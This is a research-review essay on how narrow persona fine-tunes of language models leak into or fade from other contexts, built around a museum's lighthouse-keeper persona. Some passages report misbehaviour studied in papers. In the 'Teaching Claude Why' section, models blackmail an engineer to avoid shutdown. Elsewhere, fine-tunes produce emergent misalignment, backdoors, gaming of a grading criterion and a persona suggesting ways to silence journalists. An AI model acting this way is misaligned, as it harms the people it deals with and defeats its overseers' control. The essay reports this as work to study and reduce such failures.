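Whichever layers the researchers trained, the model was about as sycophantic in other domains as in its training domain. They suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. The form of the questions may also matter. In both of the paper's printed sycophancy examples, the user gives a name and then states a belief. If the questions in other domains have the same form, a model could learn to agree with anyone who talks that way, almost regardless of the subject.

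Training late layers also seems to limit the spread of useful abilities. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, the slopes for other kinds of text and other languages again became shallower as they trained deeper layers. In that task, a shallower slope means that the skill carries over less well.

For a persona, late-layer training could therefore reduce leakage but increase reversion. The museum wants its keeper to stay out of donor letters, but it also wants him to sound like himself when a visitor asks about football. If training changes only the last layers, the model may drop the persona as soon as the conversation moves away from lamps and fog. The study varied the subject of the questions but not the system prompt, so it can't show whether the museum's system prompt would still bring out the keeper on every subject.

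Nobody knows why depth matters. One guess is that a change in the first layers affects all the later computation, including whatever determines the speaker's general attitude. By the last three layers, the next word is nearly determined, and a change there may be tied more closely to medical wording. In steering experiments, adding a direction for unsafe advice to Qwen2.5-14B's activations had the strongest effect in the middle layers, but the slopes showed no consistent trend with depth. The best layer for bringing out a trait by steering may therefore be a poor guide to which layers to train.

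### Traces in unrelated text

A fine-tune can also change a model's activations on inputs where its answers still look normal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrow fine-tunes of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some of the fine-tuned models had learned false facts from invented documents, such as wrong rules for baking cakes. Others gave harmful advice, hid a secret word in a game, or had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

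The researchers ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 random passages from the web. They recorded the activations *h* at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\right]$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a passage, *N* is the number of passages and *j* is the token's position. The passages were unrelated to the training, so one might expect the differences to average out to something meaningless.

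The average activation difference often revealed the training topic. The researchers inserted it into a prompt that makes a model name the concept an activation represents. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the most likely words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also added a magnified version of the difference to the activations while the model wrote. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a cozy cat coffee.

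To check that they weren't overinterpreting such results, the researchers gave the readings to an AI agent that knew nothing about the training. With only five prompts to try on the models, the agent identified the general purpose of 30 of the 33 fine-tunes (91%). An agent without the readings identified only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The trace remained readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the true base model, even though that difference also includes all the training that had turned the base model into an assistant. In tests with five false facts in each of two models, the agent did about as well as before. Broad chat training on its own left little or no readable trace. A fine-tune's readability probably depends more on how similar its examples are than on the amount of training.

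Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting, and tested this by removing it. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the average difference with the same part of the original activation:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}$$

*P* projects an activation onto the direction of the difference, and *I* − *P* keeps only the part at right angles to it. Replacing this direction made all three small models tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. It made the third, Gemma 3 1B, slightly worse at this, but so did replacing other directions, so that result is hard to interpret.

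The museum's training loss would encourage the same overfitting. Every exchange takes place around a lighthouse, so the model can reduce its loss by shifting all its activations slightly towards lighthouses. The effect may be smaller with 500 exchanges, because training on fewer documents weakened the trace, although those models also learned the false facts less well.

A readable trace of the fine-tune doesn't show that the character leaks into other output. The researchers produced the steered answers by magnifying the shift, and without magnification a model might write normal donor letters. They also didn't study a character trained under one fixed prefix. The shift might be much weaker in text without that prefix, especially if training includes a penalty that preserves the default persona. They warn that narrow fine-tunes may be poor stand-ins for broader training, but that matters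 less here because the museum's fine-tune is narrow.

*Diff Mining* (2026) looks for traces of fine-tuning in the model's output. It compares the scores that the base and fine-tuned models give each possible next token, before those scores are converted into probabilities, and ranks the tokens that matter most in the fine-tuned model. This works without looking inside the model, which suggests that the trace reaches the output as a small bias toward certain words.

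### What the chat template may carry

Under the *Piggyback Hypothesis*, proposed in June 2026, the tokens of the chat template carry a trained behaviour to new prompts. The same tokens surround every question, so a behaviour tied to them during training would also appear with questions on other subjects. The proposal includes a token-level regularizer.

The activation patching results from Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiments fit this idea, because behaviours that spread depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's turn than on the training prefix. But the template can't account for the whole effect, because Minder and colleagues found their traces on plain web text, even in models trained on chats.

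A simple test would be to ask a fine-tuned model the same out-of-domain questions in its usual template, in a different template and in plain text. If the trait disappears whenever the template's markers change, it depended mostly on those markers. If it also appears in the other two formats, the fine-tune has changed something more general. The plain-text result would need careful interpretation, because removing the template also weakens the assistant persona in an ordinary instruct model.

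### Old neurons, new conditions

These experiments show where a change has effects, but not whether it adds something new to the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined single neurons to find out. Each of the thousands of neurons in a layer calculates one number from the activations at the current token, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. In effect, a neuron is a small steering vector that switches on in certain contexts.

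Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the fine-tuned models had emergent misalignment and some had *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only after a trigger. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons learned in pretraining. Their comparisons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

This approach depends on neurons having a readable meaning, which researchers have long doubted because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looks at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels, and in both cases it adds the name "John". Neurons contributed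 two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, also supports using neurons, because it found that they describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

Studies that use sparse autoencoders reach a similar conclusion. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, report that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features activate and seldom forms new ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* restates the earlier finding that several of the features whose activation increased most after training on bad advice represented misaligned personas, and that these features helped cause the misaligned behaviour. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* partly replicated this in two small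 instruct models, where features for villains and gaslighting were among those that became more active.

The replication trained its autoencoders on the original models, so the villain features must have existed before the fine-tune. But these autoencoders can only represent changes in terms of the original models' features, so they could easily miss a new one. Shone and Dunlap's work is a useful check because it compares neurons directly, which is less prone to this problem.

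Even much longer training seems to reuse much of what the base model already has. Reasoning models, for example, often stop partway through a problem and return to an earlier step. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* traced part of this habit in a version of Llama 8B to a direction already present in the base model's activations. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) sorted neurons by what activates them and found similar proportions of each type before and after reasoning training. The paper calls this measure imperfect, and it would miss neurons that swapped roles. Still, fine-tuning on 500 exchanges with a lighthouse keeper gives a model far less opportunity to develop new parts than reasoning training does.

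If fine-tuning mostly changes when old parts of the model become active, then the original model should give some clue to where a new trait will appear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found such a clue in how much the original model's activations for test prompts overlapped with those for the training prompts, along the directions in which the training prompts' activations varied most. This overlap, measured before any fine-tuning, could help explain how misaligned the model's answers to those test prompts became after training. For the museum, a donor letter that the original model processes much like a visitor's question would be at greater risk of showing the new trait than a parking notice that it processes differently.

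The old parts also persist when training is meant to remove them. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had been through "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. The museum's fine-tune isn't meant to remove the assistant, so the assistant's neurons and features very probably survive it with their functions intact. The keeper can then fade without any of his training being undone. A request for a spreadsheet formula only has to activate the parts that produced the assistant before, and the 500 exchanges did little to change whether such a request activates them.

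## Mixing in other data

The most direct way to change how the model treats spreadsheet requests is to train it on such requests. The museum can add different kinds of examples to its 500 exchanges for each of three purposes: to preserve what the model could already do, to show where the keeper should stop, and to teach the model more about him.

### Replaying pretraining text

The usual way to preserve a model's old abilities during fine-tuning is to replay some of its pretraining text. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much a model needs. They pretrained base models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all the weights on a single kind of text, such as emails, code or mathematics problems. Pretraining text made up between 0% and 5% of the fine-tuning mix. They measured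 forgetting as the increase in the model's loss on pretraining text.

A share of 1% prevented most of the forgetting and hardly affected how well the models learned the new text. In the formula that the researchers fitted for each kind of text, the increase in loss is, apart from a small constant,

$$\frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}}$$

Here, *D* is the number of fine-tuning tokens, *N* is the number of parameters and *p* is the share of pretraining text. The other constants depend on the kind of text. Replay therefore reduces forgetting as a larger model would. For emails, *B* is 1,560 and α is 0.46, so 1% pretraining text has the same effect as 16.6 times as many parameters and cuts this part of the increase by nearly three-quarters. It cuts it by about half for Wikipedia articles and by 96% for mathematics problems, which differ much more from the pretraining text.

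The museum can't just copy the 1%, because its 500 exchanges contain about 50,000 tokens and the smallest dataset in the study had 300,000. It also wants to keep the assistant that writes its donor letters, and web pages contain few examples of that assistant. For an instruct model, the closer equivalent of pretraining text is chat data, preferably the original model's own answers. The replayed text should also be varied, because when Bethune and colleagues trained for a long time with only a small stock of pretraining text, the models overfitted to that text too.

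Replay can also help a model learn the new behaviour. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on four million tokens of code, mathematics or instruction following. Mixing in the best share of web text helped the models as much as having 1.09 times as much code, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.87 times as many instructions. Replay also helped larger models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained to navigate websites, reached 32.9% accuracy without replay, and replaying general chat data improved this by up to 4.5%.

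Kotha and Liang suggest replay reduces overfitting to a small dataset and steadies the first few training steps. Replay helped most when the model had seen little of the new material in pretraining. Conversations with lighthouse keepers are rare on the web, so replay might strengthen the keeper as well as protect the assistant, but the study didn't include a persona. The extra computing is trivial for 500 exchanges, since even a half-replay mix only doubles the training steps. The greater risk is that too much ordinary data prevents the character from forming. In Soligo and colleagues' medical experiment, twelve good answers for every bad one nearly eliminated the narrow behaviour they were trying to keep.

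### How ordinary examples can strengthen a trait

Ordinary data can also bring out a trait rather than dilute it, as current bird names did with a 19th-century persona. Clarke and colleagues studied this most closely with *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs show no sign of it. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists and gave it ordinary requests, such as one for a short story. The fine-tuned model never answered in German, even when the user was Michael.

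Next, they added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The model trained on this mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for anyone else. The extra training wasn't the reason, because training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps produced no German, and training on 100,000 of Michael's lists alone produced at most 4%. The names in the examples were essential, because the German disappeared in all nine settings where the researchers removed them.

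A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model predicts how strongly to show a trait by multiplying a task feature and a cue feature by one weight each and adding the results. In every training example the task feature is 3, the cue feature is 1 and the correct prediction is 1. The task has the larger number because it shapes the whole prompt, while the cue is only a name. Many pairs of weights fit these examples perfectly. Fine-tuning tends to find small changes, so take the pair with the smallest sum of squares:

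$$(w_{\text{task}},\, w_{\text{cue}}) = \frac{(3,\,1)}{3^2 + 1^2} = (0.3,\ 0.1)$$

On a new task, where the task feature is 0, the cue alone gives a prediction of only 0.1. Adding ordinary examples that have the task but not the cue, with a correct prediction of 0, forces the task weight to 0. The cue weight must then rise to 1 to fit the original examples, so the cue gives a prediction of 1 on a new task.

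For the museum, the task is answering questions about the lighthouse, the cue is the set of opening lines, and the prediction is how strongly the keeper appears:

| Prompt | Keeper exchanges only | With ordinary answers added |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse question, museum's lines | 1 | 1 |
| Lighthouse question, no lines | 0.9 | 0 |
| New subject, museum's lines | 0.1 | 1 |
| New subject, no lines | 0 | 0 |

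In this calculation, the same ordinary answers fix both leakage and reversion. The 500 exchanges always combine the museum's lines with talk of lighthouses, so they don't show which of the two should trigger the keeper persona. The model mostly learns to associate the persona with the subject. As a result, the keeper appears when people outside the museum ask about lighthouses (leakage) and fades when a visitor changes the subject (reversion).

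Clarke and colleagues' own regression penalizes large weights instead of choosing the smallest pair that fits. The fraction of the trait that the cue brings out on a new task is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where *n*ₚ is the number of examples with the trait and *n*_c is the number of ordinary ones. The constant *q* measures how closely the ordinary examples match the others, from 0 for unrelated text to 1 for the same prompts without the cue. The constants *a* and *c* are the penalty's strength divided by the squares of the task and cue features, so *c* is nine times *a* in the example above. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, *L* approaches 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 without ordinary examples and 1 with closely matching ones, the same answers as before. *L* also can't exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ) however many ordinary examples the museum adds, so they are no substitute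 for examples of the keeper.

Activation measurements support this account. The researchers recorded how far fine-tuning had moved the activations in the direction that a German instruction moves them. In a model trained only on Michael's lists, the shift was 100 units when the user was Michael and 51 for other names. In a model trained on the mixture, it was 600 for Michael and close to zero for other names. The first model had apparently learned a tendency towards German that was too weak and too widespread to show in its answers.

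The regression leaves some results unexplained. Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German without any ordinary examples when it trained on at least 50,000 of his lists. The optimizer also mattered. Models trained with AdamW, the usual choice, tied traits to the name. With a plainer optimizer, no model answered in German, and a 19th-century persona appeared about as often without the name as with it.

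In one of these experiments, models reverted while they were still being trained. Clarke and colleagues updated all of Gemma's weights in nine runs. All nine learned to answer Michael in German, but six later stopped doing so entirely, even though training continued on the same data. None of the nine LoRA runs lost the behavior. The full-weight and LoRA runs used different learning rates, so this doesn't show that LoRA is safer, but it is a good reason for the museum to save and test several versions during training.

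### Choosing the contrasting examples

The museum's exchanges show the keeper's character openly, so the model will probably learn some of it without any contrast. This makes Clarke and colleagues' experiment with risky financial advice a closer comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the advice and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions. The original model gave such answers 4.8% of the time.

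| Risky examples | Cue in the system prompt | Ordinary examples | Misaligned with the cue | Misaligned without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | None | – | 19% to 25% |
| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | – | 3% to 6% |
| 6,000 | A meaningless tag | 30,000 | 39% to 44% | At most 4% |

The ordinary examples removed the trait unless there was a cue, in which case they confined the trait to it. These examples were the original model's answers to general instructions, so contrast examples apparently don't have to closely match a trait this visible. They do have to closely match fainter traits. In the bird experiment, current names for the same species worked best, names of other species worked less well, and general instruction data had no effect.

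The safest choice is therefore to reuse the visitors' questions. If someone asks how to stop an oil lamp from smoking, the keeper answers when the prompt includes the museum's lines, perhaps with a complaint about cheap wicks, and the assistant gives a plain explanation when it doesn't. The two prompts then differ only in the museum's lines, which should determine who answers.

If the ordinary examples differ from the keeper's in some other way, the model can use that difference as the cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The museum could have the same problem if its ordinary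 examples covered only parking and tax receipts. The sea would then appear only in the keeper's examples, and an appeal to restore a lifeboat might make the model answer as the keeper.

In the regression, the best share of ordinary examples for a fixed total is half, if they match the keeper's examples perfectly. In the experiments, the cue worked best when 20% to 30% of the data had the trait. The museum could start by trying ratios from one to four ordinary answers for each of the keeper's and compare the results.

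### Inoculation prompting

Suppose the staff base the keeper's exchanges on real diaries from the 1890s, and the exchanges reproduce the diarists' prejudices as well as their voices. If nearly every example contains both, the staff can't easily pair examples that have the prejudices with examples that don't. *Inoculation prompting* handles this by adding an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, then leaving it out when the model is in use.

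Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The model learned both habits and kept them in general chat. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals. Training with an instruction to use capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish with normal capitalization. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half made the model reliably answer in French.

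This may work because of how the training loss affects the weights. A Spanish word with a low probability adds a lot to the loss and causes a large weight update. If the instruction has already raised the word's probability to nearly 100%, the weights barely change. Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as the direct instruction did. The same procedure worked less well with Alice, a character who writes in capitals, so the explanation is probably right but incomplete.

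By this reasoning, the museum's opening lines already act as an inoculation prompt for whatever they describe, which is another reason to describe the keeper in detail there.

The inoculated trait is still in the model, though, and other prompts can bring it back. Tan and colleagues found that a model inoculated while learning to write insecure code could give misaligned answers when its system prompt was "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues saw misalignment return under prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt but had the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the trait when it produces activations closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations predicted the strength of the effect better than similarity in wording did.

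Adding contrasting examples makes the trait depend even more on the inoculation prompt. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that gamed a grading criterion, under an inoculation prompt that asked for this. Under that prompt, the model's rate of misaligned answers to general questions rose from 4.3% before training to a peak of 6.7%. When 80% of the training examples were the model's own ordinary answers under a standard assistant prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and was 4.5% under the assistant prompt. A developer who trained only on the inoculated examples would have missed most of this effect.

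The same contrast can help keep a trait out of ordinary conversations. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied six combinations of models and traits, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each dataset, 95% of the examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and the other 5% showed only the wanted one. They kept the inoculation prompt on the examples showing both traits, but put the clean examples under various ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training.

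Compared with inoculating every example, this method reduced leakage of the unwanted trait in all six cases and preserved more of the wanted trait on average. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so repetition explains only part of the gain. Varied prompts also reduced leakage more than a single assistant prompt did.

The keeper's clean examples should have his voice without his prejudices. In one of Dymkiewicz and colleagues' tests, where French was the wanted trait and writing in capitals the unwanted one, clean answers with neither trait left the model speaking hardly more French than before training. Putting mixed examples under ordinary prompts by mistake increased leakage substantially, while putting clean ones under the inoculation prompt did little harm. If the staff aren't sure whether an exchange is free of prejudice, they should use the inoculation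 prompt for it.

A visitor could still bring the prejudices back by asking for them. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), models trained with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time when a user typed the plain-English name of a trait. The rate was at most 8% when the training prompt instead named the trait with an invented word, whose meaning the model learned during training. But *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which applied a similar idea at an earlier stage of training, reports that English synonyms for the invented word often still brought the behaviour back. The museum has only 500 exchanges, so it would do better to edit the prejudices out. Inoculation makes more sense for datasets too large to rewrite.

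### Teaching the reasons behind a character

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a case of apparent reversion in production models. In fictional workplaces where they could use software tools, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of their safety training was ordinary chat. The researchers think the models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories.

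In support, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one scenario when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The evidence is indirect, but if they are right, even a heavily trained assistant can revert to a stock character from fiction.

They tried several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three test scenarios:

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned |
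|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that explain the ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More of these explained answers | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the model resisting a temptation very similar to those in the tests, yet this helped only a little. To get the explanations, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the answers, then removed them before training so that the model would learn the instructions' effects without seeing them. This is almost the reverse of inoculation, in which an instruction is present only during training and the model has less need to learn its effects.

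The advice data looked much less like the tests, since a user faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it in a chat. Training on it still produced test results as good as those from a dataset 28 times its size. It also produced the best results on a broader automated audit, which suggests that the model learned more than how to pass these three tests.

The explanations may not account for the whole difference. As the last step in preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's document about Claude's values and character. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways besides adding reasons, so the result shows that their quality mattered a great deal, but not which improvements were responsible.

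Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, then gave it a small amount of general chat training. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated what the character was thinking and why it acted that way. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

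However, a model can know about a character without fully playing it. After the document training, the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model hadn't fully adopted the Claude persona, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers also tried a simpler change. When they added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to chat-based reinforcement learning, behaviour in the test scenarios improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools. The museum could try this if its keeper persona weakens while the model is booking tables or sending emails.

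These results come from one company's models and far larger datasets than the museum's. Even the advice data has 60 times as many tokens as the 500 exchanges. The problem also remained at Anthropic, where Lindsey wrote seven months later that alignment training often generalizes poorly. But the museum can easily add reasons to the exchanges it already has. If a visitor suggests putting the lamp out early to save oil, the keeper could refuse and explain that a ship he can't see may be steering by it. That reason also gives the model a basis for what he would say about sleeping through a fog or leaving his post for a wedding.

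The staff could also write logbook pages and letters to his sister, but they should put the museum's opening lines above them. Otherwise the model will learn to write as him even when those lines are absent.

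## How to test whether a narrow persona stays within its scope

The museum could take all of these precautions and still not know whether the keeper persona stays out of the donor letters. To find out, the staff should decide what the model ought to do in each situation before they train it. Afterwards it is tempting to excuse whatever the model does, for example by treating a faded persona as discretion or a stray remark about fog as charm.

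### A grid of prompts and formats

The prompt and the format both affect which character the model plays, so the test should cover combinations of the two. The third row below uses a second persona, a sea captain who talks to school groups, because traits seem to spread most easily between similar characters.

| Prompt | Chat | Email | Tool use | Late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum's lines | Keeper | Keeper if he signs it, plain if the visitor does | Keeper to the visitor, plain in the booking form | Keeper, as in the first turn |
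| No system prompt | Assistant | Assistant, in modern prose | Assistant | Assistant |
| A sea captain | Captain | Captain, without the keeper's life story | Captain to the pupils, plain in the form | Captain |
| The museum's lines, then a request to drop the character | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant, until the visitor asks for the keeper again |

Only the museum can decide some of these entries. The email test of Maiya and colleagues' characters was hard to interpret because a plain email could be either a failure to stay in character or an appropriate style for the task. Writing down who signs the email removes that ambiguity.

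In each cell, the staff can measure four things. The first is expression, or how often the keeper appears where he should. The second is leakage, or how often he, or a recognisable part of him, appears elsewhere. The third is unrequested traits, which need separate questions, such as what the speaker thinks of votes for women, because ordinary visitors' questions rarely bring them out. The fourth is general ability, such as whether the parking directions are right and the booking goes through.

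Each result needs two comparisons, both with the original model. Running that model under exactly the same prompt shows what training changed. Running it with the best keeper prompt the staff can write shows whether training was worth the effort. In late turns, this prompt-only baseline should repeat its prompt periodically. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that reinserting the full persona description into simulated conversations on a fixed schedule reduced drift, and that adaptive timing was no better overall. The paper also warns that a persona can be stable but wrong. For example, a keeper who talks like a pirate in every turn would pass any consistency test.

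The staff shouldn't average the grid into one score. Here are invented results for two versions of the keeper, as the share of answers with the right speaker:

| Cell (invented numbers) | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Museum's lines, chat | 90% | 99% |
| Museum's lines, late turns | 90% | 99% |
| No prompt, chat | 90% | 100% |
| No prompt, email | 90% | 62% |
| Average | 90% | 90% |

Version B is nearly perfect with visitors but gets 38% of donor letters wrong. Version A has a mild problem everywhere, which more training might fix. A narrowness score can hide a failure like Version B's, which is concentrated in one kind of prompt, because it averages over all the other prompts.

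### How many answers are enough

Suppose the model leaks in a share *p* of donor letters. The probability of seeing no leak in *n* independent letters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest leak rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Letters without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate |
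|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the museum sends 5,000 letters a year, up to about 50 could still be in the keeper's voice even if a test of 300 letters finds none. Lowering that limit to five takes about 3,000 test letters, again with none in the keeper's voice. The probit line can't replace this count, because its typical error was about ten percentage points.

The letters must also be independent. If the staff write 30 requests and sample ten letters for each, the 300 letters may provide less evidence than 300 independent ones would. In the worst case, each request either always causes a leak or never does, so the test amounts to 30 trials and the bound is 9.5% again. New requests therefore provide more evidence than repeated samples. Some should resemble the training data, such as an appeal to restore a lifeboat, because the bound applies only to the kind of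 request that the staff sampled.

The grid has 12 cells where the keeper should be absent. A 95% bound can fail one time in 20, so at least one of the 12 could fail up to 46% of the time. For all 12 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each can have at most a 0.4% chance of failing. For a bound of 1%, that takes about 550 clean answers per cell.

It makes sense to start with 30 answers in each of the 16 cells for the original model, the prompt-only baseline and three fine-tuned versions, or 2,400 answers in total. This would reveal any gross failure. The museum can then use thousands of samples to test the donor letters, where a rare leak would be embarrassing.

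The three fine-tuned versions should differ only in their random seed. If the museum will use one version unchanged, testing that version thoroughly is enough. But this doesn't show that the same recipe will work next year, when the staff retrain the keeper on a newer model. The formula also applies to training runs. If five out of five runs are clean, developers can be 95% confident only that the recipe fails at most 45% of the time. Few developers can do enough runs to improve much on that, so they should report each run separately and retest whatever they deploy.

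### Errors in the judge

Nobody will read all these answers, so another language model usually decides whether the keeper appears. Its mistakes matter most when leaks are rare. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the rate *p* that a judge reports when the true rate is θ:

$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Here *q*₁ is the judge's sensitivity, the share of real leaks it flags, and *q*₀ is its specificity, the share of clean answers it passes. With a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 98% and a true leak rate of 1%, the judge flags 2.9% of answers, and most of those are clean.

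Solving for θ gives a correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends along with a confidence interval:

$$\theta = \frac{p - (1 - q_0)}{q_1 - (1 - q_0)}$$

The staff would estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ by labelling some answers by hand. But if they estimated the specificity at 97% when it is really 98%, the corrected leak rate would be −0.1%. When leaks are rare, it is safer to read everything the judge flags. Among 3,000 letters, the judge in this example would flag about 86, of which 27 are real leaks. It would miss three more, so the staff should also test it on some known leaks to see how many it catches.

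The denominator of the correction, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. It can differ greatly between tested models. On biology questions, one of Fiedler's judges had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models with the same *J* can make the worse one look better, with a confidence interval that seems to confirm the wrong ranking. The museum therefore needs hand-labelled answers from both the original model and the fine-tuned one.

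A judge may also recognise the keeper's style but miss his character. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could identify the second speaker in two-turn dialogues from novels, screenplays and educational videos. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time. Twenty students and doctoral researchers scored 90.8% on examples that another model had confidently got wrong. In one dialogue, Harry Potter is thinking about Ron, and someone answers him in a measured tone. A version of Gemini chose Hermione on the grounds that Ron is usually more reactive.

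The 68.8% understates how well a judge would do on ordinary answers, since Zhou and colleagues kept only examples that a strong model found hard. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. It is still worth checking whether the judge relies on style, which the museum can do with a few dozen handwritten answers. Half would express the keeper's opinions in plain modern English, and half would give the assistant's usual advice in 1890s prose. If the judge accepts only the second half as the keeper, it is responding to old-fashioned wording.

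Simple programs can supplement a judge's scores. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long coding sessions, combines such scores with two measures that don't need a judge: whether the model's replies follow a simple format, and six countable features of the text. For donor letters, a program could search for the keeper's signature, his sister's name and a list of words like "wick".

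### How deeply a persona changes the model

The judge's question also matters, because a model can adopt a character's name and voice without its values. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) measures the two separately. It gives a model 30 test items, each with a rubric for a judge. *Persona-adoption depth* runs from 0 to 1 and combines five measures of identity, such as whether the model says it is the character and whether it keeps saying so under pressure. *Value drift* combines six measures, mostly of whether the model gives harmful or misaligned answers.

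They turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort in four ways. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort, but the scores were very different:

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tune tied to special tags, with the tags present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tune | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

When a user asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made from examples refused, while the version with the system prompt suggested turning the public against the journalists.

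The strong result for prompting is a good reason to include a prompt-only baseline, but it may not hold for the lighthouse keeper. A commenter was sceptical of it because Maiya and colleagues had found that trained characters resist adversarial prompts much better than prompted ones, and wondered whether larger models simply follow system prompts better. Voldemort also appears in a huge amount of web text, so a two-sentence prompt is enough to make a model play him. The museum invented its keeper, so no such text exists for that character. The result also varied by model. Under a system prompt, Llama-3.3-70B reached a depth of 0.96 as Voldemort, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.35.

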